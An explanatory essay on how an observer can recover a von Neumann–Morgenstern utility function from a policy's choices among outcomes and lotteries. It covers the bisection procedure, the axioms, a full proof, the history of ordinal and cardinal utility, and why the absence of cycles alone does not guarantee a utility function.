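# Turning a policy into a utility function by asking for its preferences

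## Policies, preferences and utility

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. One of its basic questions is whether an observer who knows only what an agent would choose in every situation can work out what the agent values, and how much.

The usual view is that an observer can find a utility function for an agent if the agent's choices fit together in certain ways and the observer can offer it gambles as well as sure things. A utility function assigns a number to each thing the agent might get, so that the agent always chooses as if it were seeking the highest average number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known method for finding one in the 1940s. For each thing the agent might get, the observer looks for the gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes that the agent treats as equally good. It is harder to say which conditions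 the choices have to meet, and what one may conclude about the agent from the numbers.

### The terms

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may face. "Take whatever is nearest on the tray" is a policy, and so is the much more complicated rule that leads a particular person to order tea in the afternoon. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, and it need not deliberate or have goals.

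An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, at the level of detail the analysis uses. For example, an agent might be able to end up with coffee, tea, water or nothing, and rank the four in that order. "Coffee" here stands for a whole state of affairs in which the agent has coffee, and an analysis with only these four outcomes treats hot and lukewarm coffee as the same outcome.

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a fair coin flip that yields coffee on heads and nothing on tails. An option is anything an observer can offer the policy as a choice, either a guaranteed outcome, such as tea, or a lottery, such as the coin flip.

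An agent strictly prefers $A$ to $B$, usually written $A \succ B$, when it ranks $A$ above $B$, as this one ranks coffee above tea. It is indifferent between them, written $A \sim B$, when it ranks them exactly equal, as it might rank two cups from the same pot. $A \succsim B$ covers both cases and means that the agent ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$.

Two common conditions on these rankings are completeness and transitivity. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equal. An agent that ranks coffee above tea but has no ranking between tea and the coin flip has incomplete preferences. A ranking is transitive if, whenever $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, $A$ is also at least as good as $C$. For example, if coffee is at least as good as tea, and tea is at least as good as water, then coffee must be at least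 as good as water. A transitive ranking contains no cycles, which are chains of strict preferences that return to their start, such as coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee.

Expected utility, finally, is the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a lottery $L$ that gives outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

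$$EU(L) = p_1 u(x_1) + \dots + p_n u(x_n).$$

If coffee has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the coin flip between them has expected utility 0.5.

### Reading preferences off a policy

If the agent is a program, the observer can start it in a fixed state, present two options, record which one it picks, reset it to the same state, and present the next pair. The four options in the example make six pairs. The agent picks coffee in all three pairs that include it, tea in two of its three, water in one, and no drink in none, so six answers are enough to recover the whole order.

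A policy's answers about its preferences need not form a consistent order. In the LessWrong discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one commenter claimed that a utility function can reproduce any behaviour a computer can. Wei Dai replied with a small program that outputs A when offered A and B, B when offered B and C, and C when offered C and A, with a reset between choices. A utility function for these choices would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible. No utility function over A, B and C can therefore reproduce this behaviour, although others in the thread replied that a utility function over more finely described outcomes could.

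The procedure also assumes that the policy specifies what the agent would choose even in cases that will never arise. Few people, for example, have had to choose between a cup of tea and a 37 per cent chance of coffee. The observer therefore needs to know the agent's dispositions, meaning what it would do if the choice came up, and not just its past choices. If "prefers" meant only "has faced this choice and picked that one", most pairs of options would have no ranking and completeness would fail.

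A hypothetical question can change the beliefs of the person answering it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone who wants peace in Syria and would also like to play the piano. To compare the two desires, an observer offers her a choice between certain peace and a lottery that gives peace with probability 1/4 and the ability to play the piano with probability 3/4. If she took the offer seriously, she would learn that one of the two things is about to come true. Her answer would then reflect her beliefs after the offer, but the observer wanted to know about her beliefs before it. A reset does not help, because it removes only the traces of earlier questions, and this information comes from the present one. When the choice is between drinks, the effect is small enough to ignore.

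The reset keeps the agent's memory of earlier choices from affecting its later answers. An agent that has just had coffee may want water next, so without a reset the observer would be comparing answers from an agent in two different conditions. The order of the options must not matter either. A policy that always takes the first item will pick coffee from "coffee or tea" and tea from "tea or coffee", and neither pick is evidence of a preference between the drinks. Offering each pair in both orders reveals this. The agent must also understand the options. Someone who turns down a banana because she thinks it is wax has not shown that she prefers apples to bananas.

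A single pick does not distinguish strict preference from indifference, because an agent that ranks tea and coffee as equal still has to take one of them. The observer can repeat the question and look for a mixture of answers, but this fails if an indifferent policy always breaks ties the same way. The observer can also allow a third reply, "either", or add a tiny bonus first to one drink and then to the other. If the bonus decides the choice both times, however small it is, the agent is indifferent or very nearly so. The standard theory mostly takes the relations $\succ$ and $\sim$ as given. That is reasonable for a theorem, but inferring those relations from a policy's picks requires its own assumptions.

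### What the order leaves open

Suppose the observer has the order coffee, tea, water, nothing. The numbers 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0 fit this order, and so do 100, 2, 1, 0, because the six recorded choices only require each option to have a larger number than the options below it.

| Option | First list | Second list | Second list divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Tea | 0.8 | 2 | 0.02 |
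| Water | 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between coffee and nothing | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |

The two lists differ by more than a change of units, such as from centimetres to inches, as the third column of numbers shows. When coffee is set to 1 and nothing to 0 in both lists, tea is at 0.8 in the first, nearly as good as coffee, but at 0.02 in the second, barely better than nothing. If the agent chooses only among outcomes that are certain, its choices will fit both lists equally well. Such choices give only an ordinal utility, in which the order of the numbers is meaningful but their sizes are not.

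The two lists imply different preferences in the last row. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility and is offered tea for certain or the coin flip. With the first list it takes the tea, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. With the second it takes the coin flip, since 50 is more than 2. One choice that involves risk can therefore distinguish the two lists, which no number of choices among sure things could do.

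Expected utility needs more than an order, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how much more by comparison with other scales. Length is measured on a ratio scale, where only the unit is a matter of convention. An arm four times as long as a pencil is four times as long in inches too. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which differ in their zero as well as their unit. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature twice the first. Differences can still be compared, because the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal on both scales, at 18 degrees each in Fahrenheit. Ratio and interval scales both count as cardinal, in contrast to ordinal scales.

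Expected utility needs only an interval scale, because changing the unit and the zero point never changes which of two lotteries has the higher average utility. We therefore don't have to explain why coffee should be 1 rather than 100, or what it would mean to want coffee twice as much as tea. But once coffee is set at 1 and getting nothing at 0, we do have to explain why tea should be 0.8 rather than 0.02.

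### From ordinalism to von Neumann and Morgenstern

Bocconi University's *Were Jevons Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* recounts the standard history, in which William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger, Léon Walras and other economists from about 1870 on treated utility as cardinally measurable. In this account, Vilfredo Pareto began a move away from measurement around 1900, and John Hicks completed it with *Value and Capital* in 1939. The historian Moscati points out that today's division between cardinal and ordinal has shaped this story. In the older, classical view, measuring a thing meant finding its ratio to a unit, a stricter requirement than an interval scale.

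Pareto took preference as the basic notion and treated utility as a numerical index of it, according to *Ordinal Utility*, a chapter on the period. Between 1907 and 1912, Franz Čuhel and Ludwig von Mises argued for an ordinal approach in Austria, independently of Pareto and against Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that one could identify a unit of utility. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory*, a later statement of the ordinalist position, says that a choice "can only demonstrate one alternative being preferred to another". This is correct for sure things, as the two lists of numbers show, but too strong as a claim about choice in general. A single choice among lotteries also shows only that the agent prefers one option to another, but a set of such choices can rule out the first list or the second.

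Ordinalism threatened the advice to maximise expected utility, which makes no sense if utilities have no sizes to average. The tea drinker's best choice would depend on which list of numbers somebody happened to write down. Part of the motive for ordinalism was a wider positivist movement, which wanted to rid science of claims that no observation could test. Few philosophers or psychologists now accept that programme, but the question of what makes a utility correct remains. If 0.8 is the right number for tea, some fact about the agent that is not itself a number must make it right.

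Frank Ramsey found a candidate for that fact in 1926, in a draft called "Truth and Probability". He looked at how an agent chooses when it is uncertain what it will get. Ramsey did not assume coins with known odds. He looked instead for a proposition the agent doesn't care about either way, say that the number of stars is even. The observer offers two gambles: coffee if the number is even and nothing if it is odd, or the reverse. Write $q$ for the agent's degree of belief that the number is even. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles and ranks them by expected utility, then

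$$q\,u(\text{coffee}) + (1-q)\,u(\text{nothing}) = q\,u(\text{nothing}) + (1-q)\,u(\text{coffee}),$$

and since the agent prefers coffee to nothing, $q$ must be 1/2. Any outcome that the agent ranks equal to one of these gambles lies exactly halfway between coffee and nothing, at 0.5. An outcome it ranks equal to an even gamble between nothing and that midpoint lies at 0.25, and so on by repeated halving. With utilities in hand, Ramsey could work out how strongly the agent believes other propositions, which was his real aim.

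The method needs a rich supply of outcomes. An agent whose true utilities are 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 has no drink at the midpoint, so the halving cannot start until somebody finds a fifth drink that happens to sit there. Ramsey laid down axioms to guarantee that such outcomes exist, and it is hard to see why a rational agent should have to satisfy them. The essay was also more of a sketch than a finished theory. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes its representation theorem as "somewhat incomplete". (A representation theorem is a proof that preferences which meet certain conditions match some numerical function.)

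Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and, with Morgenstern, published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. They took probabilities as known, so the observer can adjust the odds instead of the outcomes and doesn't need a fifth drink. In the first edition they discussed the result mostly in words and promised a proof elsewhere. The proof appeared as an appendix to the second edition in 1947. It showed that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and also meet conditions on how the agent treats mixtures of options, then there is a utility function for which ranking lotteries by expected utility matches the agent's own ranking. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

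Not all economists took this as a refutation of ordinalism. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) recount that neoclassical economists remained reluctant to admit cardinal utility even after von Neumann and Morgenstern, and by the standards of today's microeconomics a cardinal function is still not a legitimate representation of choice data. The drinks example helps explain this reluctance. Suppose that choices among lotteries place tea at 0.8 and water at 0.3. The step from water to tea is then 0.5, and the step from tea to coffee is 0.2. These differences might measure strength of preference, so that the agent itself values the first step more than the second. Or they might only summarize which gambles the agent accepts. Baccelli and Mongin credit the philosopher Patrick Suppes with the main departure from ordinalism based on the first interpretation. In his view, utilities represent differences in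 preference but remain tied to choices.

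## How the construction works, step by step

The choice between tea and the coin flip showed only whether tea's utility is above or below 0.5. An observer can measure tea's utility as precisely as they like by changing the odds and asking again. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction does this for every outcome. Their theorem gives the conditions under which the resulting numbers also predict choices the observer never asked about.

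### The procedure

All the questions about odds use the same kind of gamble. A reference lottery gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst outcome otherwise. We can write it $R(p)$. With the drinks, $R(0.5)$ is the coin flip between coffee and nothing, $R(1)$ is coffee for certain, and $R(0)$ is nothing for certain. The observer works through four steps:

1. Compare the outcomes in pairs to find the best, $b$, and the worst, $w$.
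2. Set $u(b) = 1$ and $u(w) = 0$. If the policy ranks $b$ and $w$ equal, it ranks all the outcomes equal, so give every outcome 0 and stop.
3. For each other outcome $x$, search for its indifference probability, which is the $p$ at which the policy ranks $R(p)$ equal to $x$. Offer $x$ against $R(0.5)$ first. If the policy takes $x$, try a higher $p$, and if it takes the lottery, try a lower one. Always go to the middle of the range that is still possible.
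4. Use that probability as the utility of $x$.

The search in step 3 is called bisection, because each answer cuts the remaining range in half. It relies on the policy switching only once as $p$ rises. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has a proof that this happens whenever preferences are complete and transitive and the agent always prefers a higher chance of the better outcome. If such an agent takes the lottery at $p = 0.9$, it will also take it at 0.95, so the observer doesn't need to ask.

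The textbook chapter *Utilities* presents the same search as a raffle with 100 tickets. Alice ranks $A$ above $B$ and $B$ above $C$, and the raffle starts with 50 tickets for $A$ and 50 for $C$. If she would rather have $B$ than a ticket, the observer turns some of the $C$ tickets into $A$ tickets. If she would rather have a ticket, the observer does the opposite. In the chapter's example, she becomes indifferent when 75 tickets are for $A$, so $B$ gets a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 on a scale from 0 to 8. On any such scale, $B$ lies three quarters of the way up from $C$ to $A$. The chapter describes this as Alice wanting $B$ 75 per cent as much as $A$, but ratios like that mean nothing on an interval scale.

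Suppose the agent is indifferent between tea and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of coffee, the best outcome, and a 20 per cent chance of nothing, the worst. Tea's utility is the chance of the best outcome, 0.8. It is easy to record the chance of the worst outcome by mistake. That would put tea at 0.2 and water, whose utility is 0.3, at 0.7, which reverses their order.

### How many questions it takes

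To find the best and worst of $n$ outcomes, the observer can first compare them in pairs, say coffee against water and tea against nothing. The best outcome is then among the winners and the worst is among the losers. If $n$ is even, these comparisons take $n/2$ questions. Finding the best winner takes another $n/2 - 1$, and so does finding the worst loser. The total is $3n/2 - 2$, which is 4 questions for these four outcomes and 1,498 for a thousand.

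This shortcut assumes transitivity. Without it there may be no best outcome to find. The program that picks A over B, B over C and C over A can choose between every pair, but it has no best option. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, says that completeness guarantees a best and a worst prize in any finite set, but this also requires transitivity.

An observer who also wants to check transitivity has to ask about every pair, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ questions. If the policy prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, it could still prefer water to coffee, which would complete a cycle. The full check takes 6 questions for the four drinks and 499,500 for a thousand outcomes, and it still leaves out lotteries. There are infinitely many of those, so no finite set of answers can prove that the policy ranks them without cycles, and the observer eventually has to assume that it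 does.

The search for utilities needs few questions by comparison. After $k$ answers the remaining range is $1/2^k$ wide, so seven answers narrow it to 1/128, or about 0.008. The table shows the search for an agent whose indifference probability for tea is 0.8.

| Question | Chance of coffee in the lottery | The agent takes | Remaining range for tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | tea | 0.5 to 1 |
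| 2 | 0.75 | tea | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | the lottery | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | the lottery | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 5 | 0.7813 | tea | 0.7813 to 0.8125 |
| 6 | 0.7969 | tea | 0.7969 to 0.8125 |
| 7 | 0.8047 | the lottery | 0.7969 to 0.8047 |

Three more questions would bring the range below 0.001. With seven questions for each outcome other than the best and worst, the whole procedure takes 18 questions for the four drinks and 8,484 for a thousand outcomes. The observer doesn't have to sort the outcomes first, because the utilities put them in order, except where two outcomes end up in the same narrow range.

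The search never reaches exactly 0.8, because it tries only halves, quarters, eighths and so on. The observer could offer $R(0.8)$ directly, but no finite number of picks can reveal indifference. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) makes the general point that an observer who can only place a quantity inside an interval, however small, can never confirm that it equals a particular number. So we can prove from conditions on the policy that an exact utility exists, but the observer can only find a range for it.

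Prasad also considers the theorem when a statement counts as true only if somebody could verify it. The usual proof then fails, partly because the construction begins by sorting policies into those that rank everything equal and those that strictly prefer something to something else, and an observer may not be able to establish which kind a given policy is. Prasad restores the theorem by adding the assumption that every policy is one kind or the other. Standard proofs don't state this assumption because it is always true in ordinary logic.

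### Using the numbers

The same search puts water between 0.2969 and 0.3047. Suppose the exact indifference probabilities are 0.8 for tea and 0.3 for water. Then the utilities of coffee, tea, water and nothing are

$$u = (1,\ 0.8,\ 0.3,\ 0).$$

The observer now offers the agent a new choice, between water for certain and a lottery that gives tea or nothing with equal probability. The expected utility of the lottery is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.40$ and the utility of water is 0.30, so the agent should take the lottery. The observer never asked about this pair, or about any lottery that included tea, so the prediction could easily fail. If the agent takes the water, either the observer measured badly or the policy violates one of the theorem's conditions.

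The procedure works the same way for quantities already measured in numbers, such as money. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of an agent whose outcomes range from nothing to \$1,000,000. The agent prefers \$300,000 to an even chance of the million, but prefers the even chance to \$275,000. The amount with utility 0.5 therefore lies between \$275,000 and \$300,000, well below \$500,000. The agent would give up \$500,000 only for more than a 73 per cent chance of the million, so \$500,000 has a utility of about 0.73.

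The utility of \$999,000 for this agent is about 0.9997, so it would pay \$1,000 to get rid of a 0.03 per cent chance of losing everything. An insurer covering this risk would pay out \$300 on average, so both sides would be better off at a price of \$600. The observer gets the utility curve from the agent's answers, without assuming anything about how money relates to utility.

### The conditions

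The theorem requires completeness and transitivity for all options, including lotteries. Transitivity applies to indifference as well as strict preference, which is a stronger requirement than it may seem. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, describes someone who is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by less than some tiny amount. If their preferences are transitive, these indifferences chain together, so they must also be indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. Similarly, an agent that is indifferent between any two reference lotteries whose chances of coffee differ by less than 1 per cent must, if its preferences are transitive, be indifferent between coffee and nothing.

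The two further conditions concern mixtures. The expression $pA + (1-p)C$ means the lottery that gives option $A$ with probability $p$ and option $C$ otherwise, so the plus sign stands for mixing rather than ordinary addition.

**Continuity.** If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some probability $p$ from 0 to 1 for which

$$B \sim pA + (1-p)C.$$

For tea, continuity means that the agent is indifferent between tea and some gamble $R(p)$, which gives coffee with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. An agent that refuses any risk of going without a drink violates continuity. It chooses tea over $R(p)$ for every $p$ below 1, so bisection converges to 1 even though the agent prefers coffee to tea.

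**Independence.** For any options $A$, $B$ and $C$, and any probability $p$ greater than 0 and at most 1,

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C.$$

If the agent prefers tea to water, it must also prefer an even chance of tea or nothing to an even chance of water or nothing. The same therefore holds for strict preference and for indifference, so mixing both options with $C$ in the same proportion never creates, removes or reverses a preference.

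Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining that a coin decides whether the agent gets $C$ or its choice of $A$ or $B$. If the agent gets $C$, its choice makes no difference. Otherwise it gets what it chose, and it prefers $A$. So it seems reasonable to choose $A$ before seeing how the coin landed. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the agent cares only about what it ends up with in each case, not about how the cases compare. People often violate independence in experiments.

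The condition has to exclude the case in which $C$ is certain. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's printed version allows the probability of $C$ to equal 1. Both mixtures are then $C$, and the policy ranks $C$ equal to itself. Read literally, the condition would therefore require the policy to rank every pair of options equal.

The proof also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is the same option as a single lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, an even chance of $R(0.8)$ or nothing gives coffee with probability 0.4, so it counts as the same option as $R(0.4)$. Denti builds this assumption into the definition of a lottery, which records only the final probability of each outcome. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists it as a separate condition, nicknamed "no fun in gambling". An agent that enjoys the suspense of two draws would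 violate it. The observer could still apply the theorem to this agent, but only by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that coffee after two draws was a different outcome from coffee after one.

### The proof

Suppose a policy meets these conditions and there are finitely many outcomes, with $b \succ w$. We want to show that the policy ranks all lotteries by expected utility, with the numbers from the procedure as the utilities. The argument below is close to Denti's.

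We first show that the policy prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, meaning that $R(p) \succ R(q)$ whenever $p > q$. We start with the case $q = 0$. $R(p)$ is a mixture of $b$ and $w$ in which $b$ has probability $p$. If we replace $b$ with $w$ in this mixture, we get $w$ for certain. Since $b \succ w$, independence implies that $R(p) \succ w$.

For $q$ between 0 and $p$, we can think of $R(q)$ as a diluted version of $R(p)$:

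$$R(q) = \frac{q}{p}\,R(p) + \left(1 - \frac{q}{p}\right) w.$$

For example, $R(0.6)$ is a three-in-four chance of $R(0.8)$ and otherwise $w$, because three quarters of 0.8 is 0.6. If we replace the $w$ on the right with $R(p)$, the mixture becomes $R(p)$ for certain. We already know that $R(p) \succ w$, so by independence the replacement is an improvement, and $R(p) \succ R(q)$. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists this result as a separate condition, called monotonicity, but it follows from independence.

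Next, each outcome $x$ has exactly one indifference probability. There is at least one, by continuity, because $x$ lies between $b$ and $w$. There can't be two. If $x$ were equal to both $R(p)$ and $R(q)$ with $p > q$, then by transitivity $R(p) \sim R(q)$, and we have just shown that $R(p) \succ R(q)$. We can therefore define $u(x)$ as the one probability for which

$$x \sim R(u(x)).$$

This gives $u(b) = 1$ and $u(w) = 0$, as in the procedure.

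Denti derives the indifference probability from a continuity condition that doesn't mention indifference. The condition is that the set of all $p$ for which $R(p)$ is at least as good as $x$, and the set of all $p$ for which $x$ is at least as good as $R(p)$, are both closed, meaning that each includes its boundary points. By completeness, every $p$ from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of the sets. Neither set is empty, since $R(1)$ is at least as good as $x$ and $x$ is at least as good as $R(0)$. Two non-empty closed sets that together cover an interval must share a point. The policy ranks $R(p)$ and $x$ equal at that point, and bisection closes in on it.

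Now take any lottery $L$ that gives outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Replace $x_1$ in it with $R(u(x_1))$. The policy ranks the two equal, so by independence the new lottery is exactly as good as $L$. Do the same for $x_2$, and so on to $x_n$. Each replacement leaves the policy indifferent, and by transitivity it is indifferent between $L$ and the final result:

$$L \sim p_1 R(u(x_1)) + \dots + p_n R(u(x_n)).$$

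Every branch of the lottery on the right ends in either $b$ or $w$, so it is itself a reference lottery. The probability of $b$ in it is the chance of reaching each branch times the chance of $b$ on that branch, added up:

$$p_1 u(x_1) + \dots + p_n u(x_n) = EU(L).$$

So $L \sim R(EU(L))$. The expected utility of a lottery $L$ is the probability of the best outcome in the reference lottery that the policy ranks equal to $L$.

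Lecture slides from Columbia University illustrate this step with four prizes and two lotteries over the middle two. With the drinks, one lottery gives tea with probability 0.25 and water with probability 0.75. Replacing the tea with an 80 per cent chance of coffee and the water with a 30 per cent chance of coffee gives a total chance of coffee of $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.425$. The other lottery swaps the probabilities of tea and water, so the same replacement gives $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.675$. An agent choosing between the two lotteries is in effect choosing between a 42.5 and a 67.5 per cent chance of coffee.

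The theorem follows. For any two lotteries $L$ and $M$, the policy ranks $L$ equal to $R(EU(L))$ and $M$ equal to $R(EU(M))$. By transitivity, it ranks $L$ and $M$ in the same order as these two reference lotteries, and we know that it ranks reference lotteries by the chance of the best outcome. Therefore

$$L \succsim M \quad \text{if and only if} \quad EU(L) \geq EU(M).$$

The converse is also true: any policy that ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all the conditions. Its ranking is complete and transitive because the order of the real numbers is. To satisfy continuity when $A$ is strictly better than $C$, we can take

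$$p = \frac{EU(B) - EU(C)}{EU(A) - EU(C)}.$$

If $A$ and $C$ are equal, $B$ must be equal to both, and any $p$ will do. Independence holds because the term $(1-p)\,EU(C)$ cancels from both sides of the comparison. The conditions are therefore necessary as well as sufficient for ranking lotteries by expected utility. Anyone who thinks a sensible agent could do otherwise has to reject at least one of them, or the assumption that lotteries with the same final probabilities are the same.

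### Without a best or worst outcome

The proof used a best and a worst outcome to define the reference lotteries. A finite list of outcomes always has both, but an infinite one may not. For example, if more money is always better and there is no limit to the amount, no outcome is best.

Any two strictly ranked outcomes can serve as the fixed points instead. Call them anchors, with $a \succ c$, and set $u(a) = 1$ and $u(c) = 0$. An outcome between the anchors gets its indifference probability as before. For an outcome $x$ above $a$, the observer turns the question round and looks for the probability $p$ at which

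$$a \sim p\,x + (1-p)\,c.$$

Suppose the agent is indifferent between an outcome with utility 1 and a gamble that gives $x$ with probability $p$ and an outcome with utility 0 otherwise. For utilities to average correctly, $1 = p\,u(x) + (1-p) \times 0$, so $u(x) = 1/p$. For example, suppose champagne becomes available after the observer has measured the four drinks, and the agent is indifferent between coffee and a 40 per cent chance of champagne with nothing otherwise. Champagne then has utility $1/0.4 = 2.5$, and the other four utilities can stay as they are.

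Denti leaves outcomes below the bottom anchor to the reader. For such an outcome $x$, the observer finds the $p$ at which the policy is indifferent between $c$ and a lottery that gives $a$ with probability $p$ and $x$ otherwise. Then $0 = p + (1-p)\,u(x)$, so $u(x) = -p/(1-p)$.

We can check both formulas on the original drinks by using tea and water as the anchors:

| Drink | Question | Indifference probability | Utility with tea and water as anchors | Original utility |
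|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Tea, or coffee with probability $p$ and otherwise water? | 5/7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Tea | none, as it is the top anchor | – | 1 | 0.8 |
| Water | none, as it is the bottom anchor | – | 0 | 0.3 |
| Nothing | Water, or tea with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing? | 3/8 | −0.6 | 0 |

Doubling each original number and subtracting 0.6 gives the new one, so the two lists differ only in their unit and zero point. They rank all lotteries over the drinks the same way.

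To prove that this works in general, Denti looks at all the options between an upper and a lower limit, with the anchors inside. The limits act as the best and worst options in that range, so the earlier proof gives a utility function there, which can be rescaled to put the anchors at 1 and 0. A wider range gives another function. The two must agree wherever both apply, because each option's indifference probability with the anchors fixes its value. Some range is wide enough to include any two given options, so the functions combine into a single one for all options.

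Precision matters more for outcomes far from the anchors. If the indifference probability for some very good outcome is 0.02, its utility is 50. An observer who knows the probability only to within 0.01 can say only that the utility lies between about 33 and 100. The observer can get a better estimate by measuring the outcome against a closer anchor or by bisecting for longer.

The theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many possible results, even when the list of outcomes is infinite. The replacement argument does not apply to a lottery with infinitely many results, because it would require infinitely many replacements. The expected utility of such a lottery can also be infinite or undefined.

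### A more general version, and proofs checked by computer

Israel Herstein and John Milnor published a more general theorem in 1953, in "An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility". The proof only requires mixing options, so Herstein and Milnor replaced the set of lotteries with what they called a mixture set, which is any collection of things that one can mix in proportions according to a few rules.

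Qin and Shubik (2015) restate these rules. The order in which we name the two ingredients must not matter, and nested mixtures must multiply out in the ordinary way:

$$\lambda[\mu a + (1-\mu) b] + (1-\lambda) b = \lambda\mu\, a + (1 - \lambda\mu)\, b.$$

This is the rule that turned an even chance of $R(0.8)$ or nothing into $R(0.4)$.

Herstein and Milnor's continuity condition is the one about closed sets of probabilities that Denti uses. It refers only to numbers between 0 and 1, so it doesn't require a definition of closeness between lotteries. Their independence condition is weaker than the one above. It applies only to indifference and even mixtures. If $A \sim B$, then an even mixture of $A$ and $C$ ranks equally with an even mixture of $B$ and $C$. Mixing again extends this to quarters, eighths and so on, much as Ramsey built his scale by repeated halving, and continuity extends it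 to the proportions in between. As Denti notes, the weaker condition makes the theorem considerably harder to prove.

What they obtain is a function $U$ that ranks all the options as the agent does and satisfies

$$U(\alpha A + (1-\alpha) B) = \alpha\, U(A) + (1-\alpha)\, U(B).$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a special case. A lottery over finitely many outcomes is a mixture of those outcomes, so applying the equation repeatedly gives $U$ of the lottery as the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' $U$ values.

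Two papers formalise the theorem in proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof against the rules of logic. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) uses Isabelle, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses Lean 4, for finite sets of outcomes. Li's proof has the same structure as the one above. It shows that a higher chance of the better option is better, that each middle option has a unique indifference probability, and that these probabilities work as utilities.

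A proof assistant checks that a conclusion follows from the stated conditions, not that those conditions are the intended ones, and Li's printed version of continuity has a flaw. It requires that whenever $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $B$ is at least as good as $C$, and $A$ is strictly better than $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$, with a positive chance of each, is strictly better than $B$. But $B$ can be the same lottery as $A$. If both are coffee and $C$ is nothing, the agent must prefer some gamble between coffee and nothing to coffee for certain, which violates independence. An agent with any strict preference therefore cannot meet all of Li's conditions as printed, so the theorem as stated covers only agents that are indifferent between everything.

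To fix the flaw, continuity should apply only when $A$ is strictly better than $B$ and $B$ is strictly better than $C$, which is how textbooks usually state this form of the condition. The flaw does not cast doubt on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which the proof above is enough to establish.

Li also includes a routine for computing a utility function from a policy's answers. The routine calls a function that Li labels a placeholder, which returns 0 for every outcome. To get meaningful utilities, someone would have to replace the placeholder with a search such as bisection and decide how narrow the range must be before the search stops.

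## What the absence of cycles does not guarantee

The proof needed completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and only transitivity concerns cycles. People often shorten the theorem to the claim that a policy has a utility function as long as its preferences contain no cycles. This claim is true in one case, which doesn't include lotteries. In other cases, an agent without cycles may have no utility function, or the procedure may return numbers that predict its choices wrongly.

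### Where the short claim is true

Suppose there are finitely many options and the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair. If it prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, it must also prefer $A$ to $C$, because preferring $C$ to $A$ would complete a cycle. Its preferences are therefore transitive. The observer can give each option the number of options it beats: 3 for coffee, 2 for tea, 1 for water and 0 for nothing. If $A$ beats $B$, it also beats everything that $B$ beats, so $A$ gets a larger number than $B$, and the numbers form an ordinal utility.

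This argument can't extend to lotteries, because continuity requires some ties, such as the one between tea and a gamble $R(p)$. If an agent strictly ranked every pair of options, including lotteries, there would be no indifference probability for the observer to find.

The absence of cycles guarantees less once we allow ties. Any finite set of options without cycles contains at least one option that no other option beats. Otherwise we could keep moving from each option to one that beats it until we returned to an option we had already visited, which would complete a cycle. The observer can give the unbeaten option the highest number, set it aside, and repeat with the rest, using lower numbers each time. Whenever the agent strictly prefers one option to another, the preferred option then has the larger number, but options between which the agent is indifferent also get different numbers.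 The observer can therefore use the numbers to pick an option that the agent would accept, but not to find every such option.

An ordinal utility that also gets the ties right needs a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives this condition for finite sets. Strict preference must never run both ways between two options, and whenever $A \succ B$, any third option $C$ must be worse than $A$ or better than $B$. The second part, called negative transitivity, holds for any ranking by numbers, because if $u(A) > u(B)$, no number can be both at least $u(A)$ and at most $u(B)$.

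### Differences too small to notice

An agent that notices only differences above one unit has three options, with inner values of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 that are hidden from the observer. It prefers the 1.4 option to the 0 option and is indifferent in the other two pairs. With only one strict preference, there can be no cycle. But a utility function would have to assign equal numbers to the options in each indifferent pair, which would make all three equal and contradict the strict preference. Negative transitivity fails because the middle option is neither noticeably worse than the top one nor noticeably better than the bottom one.

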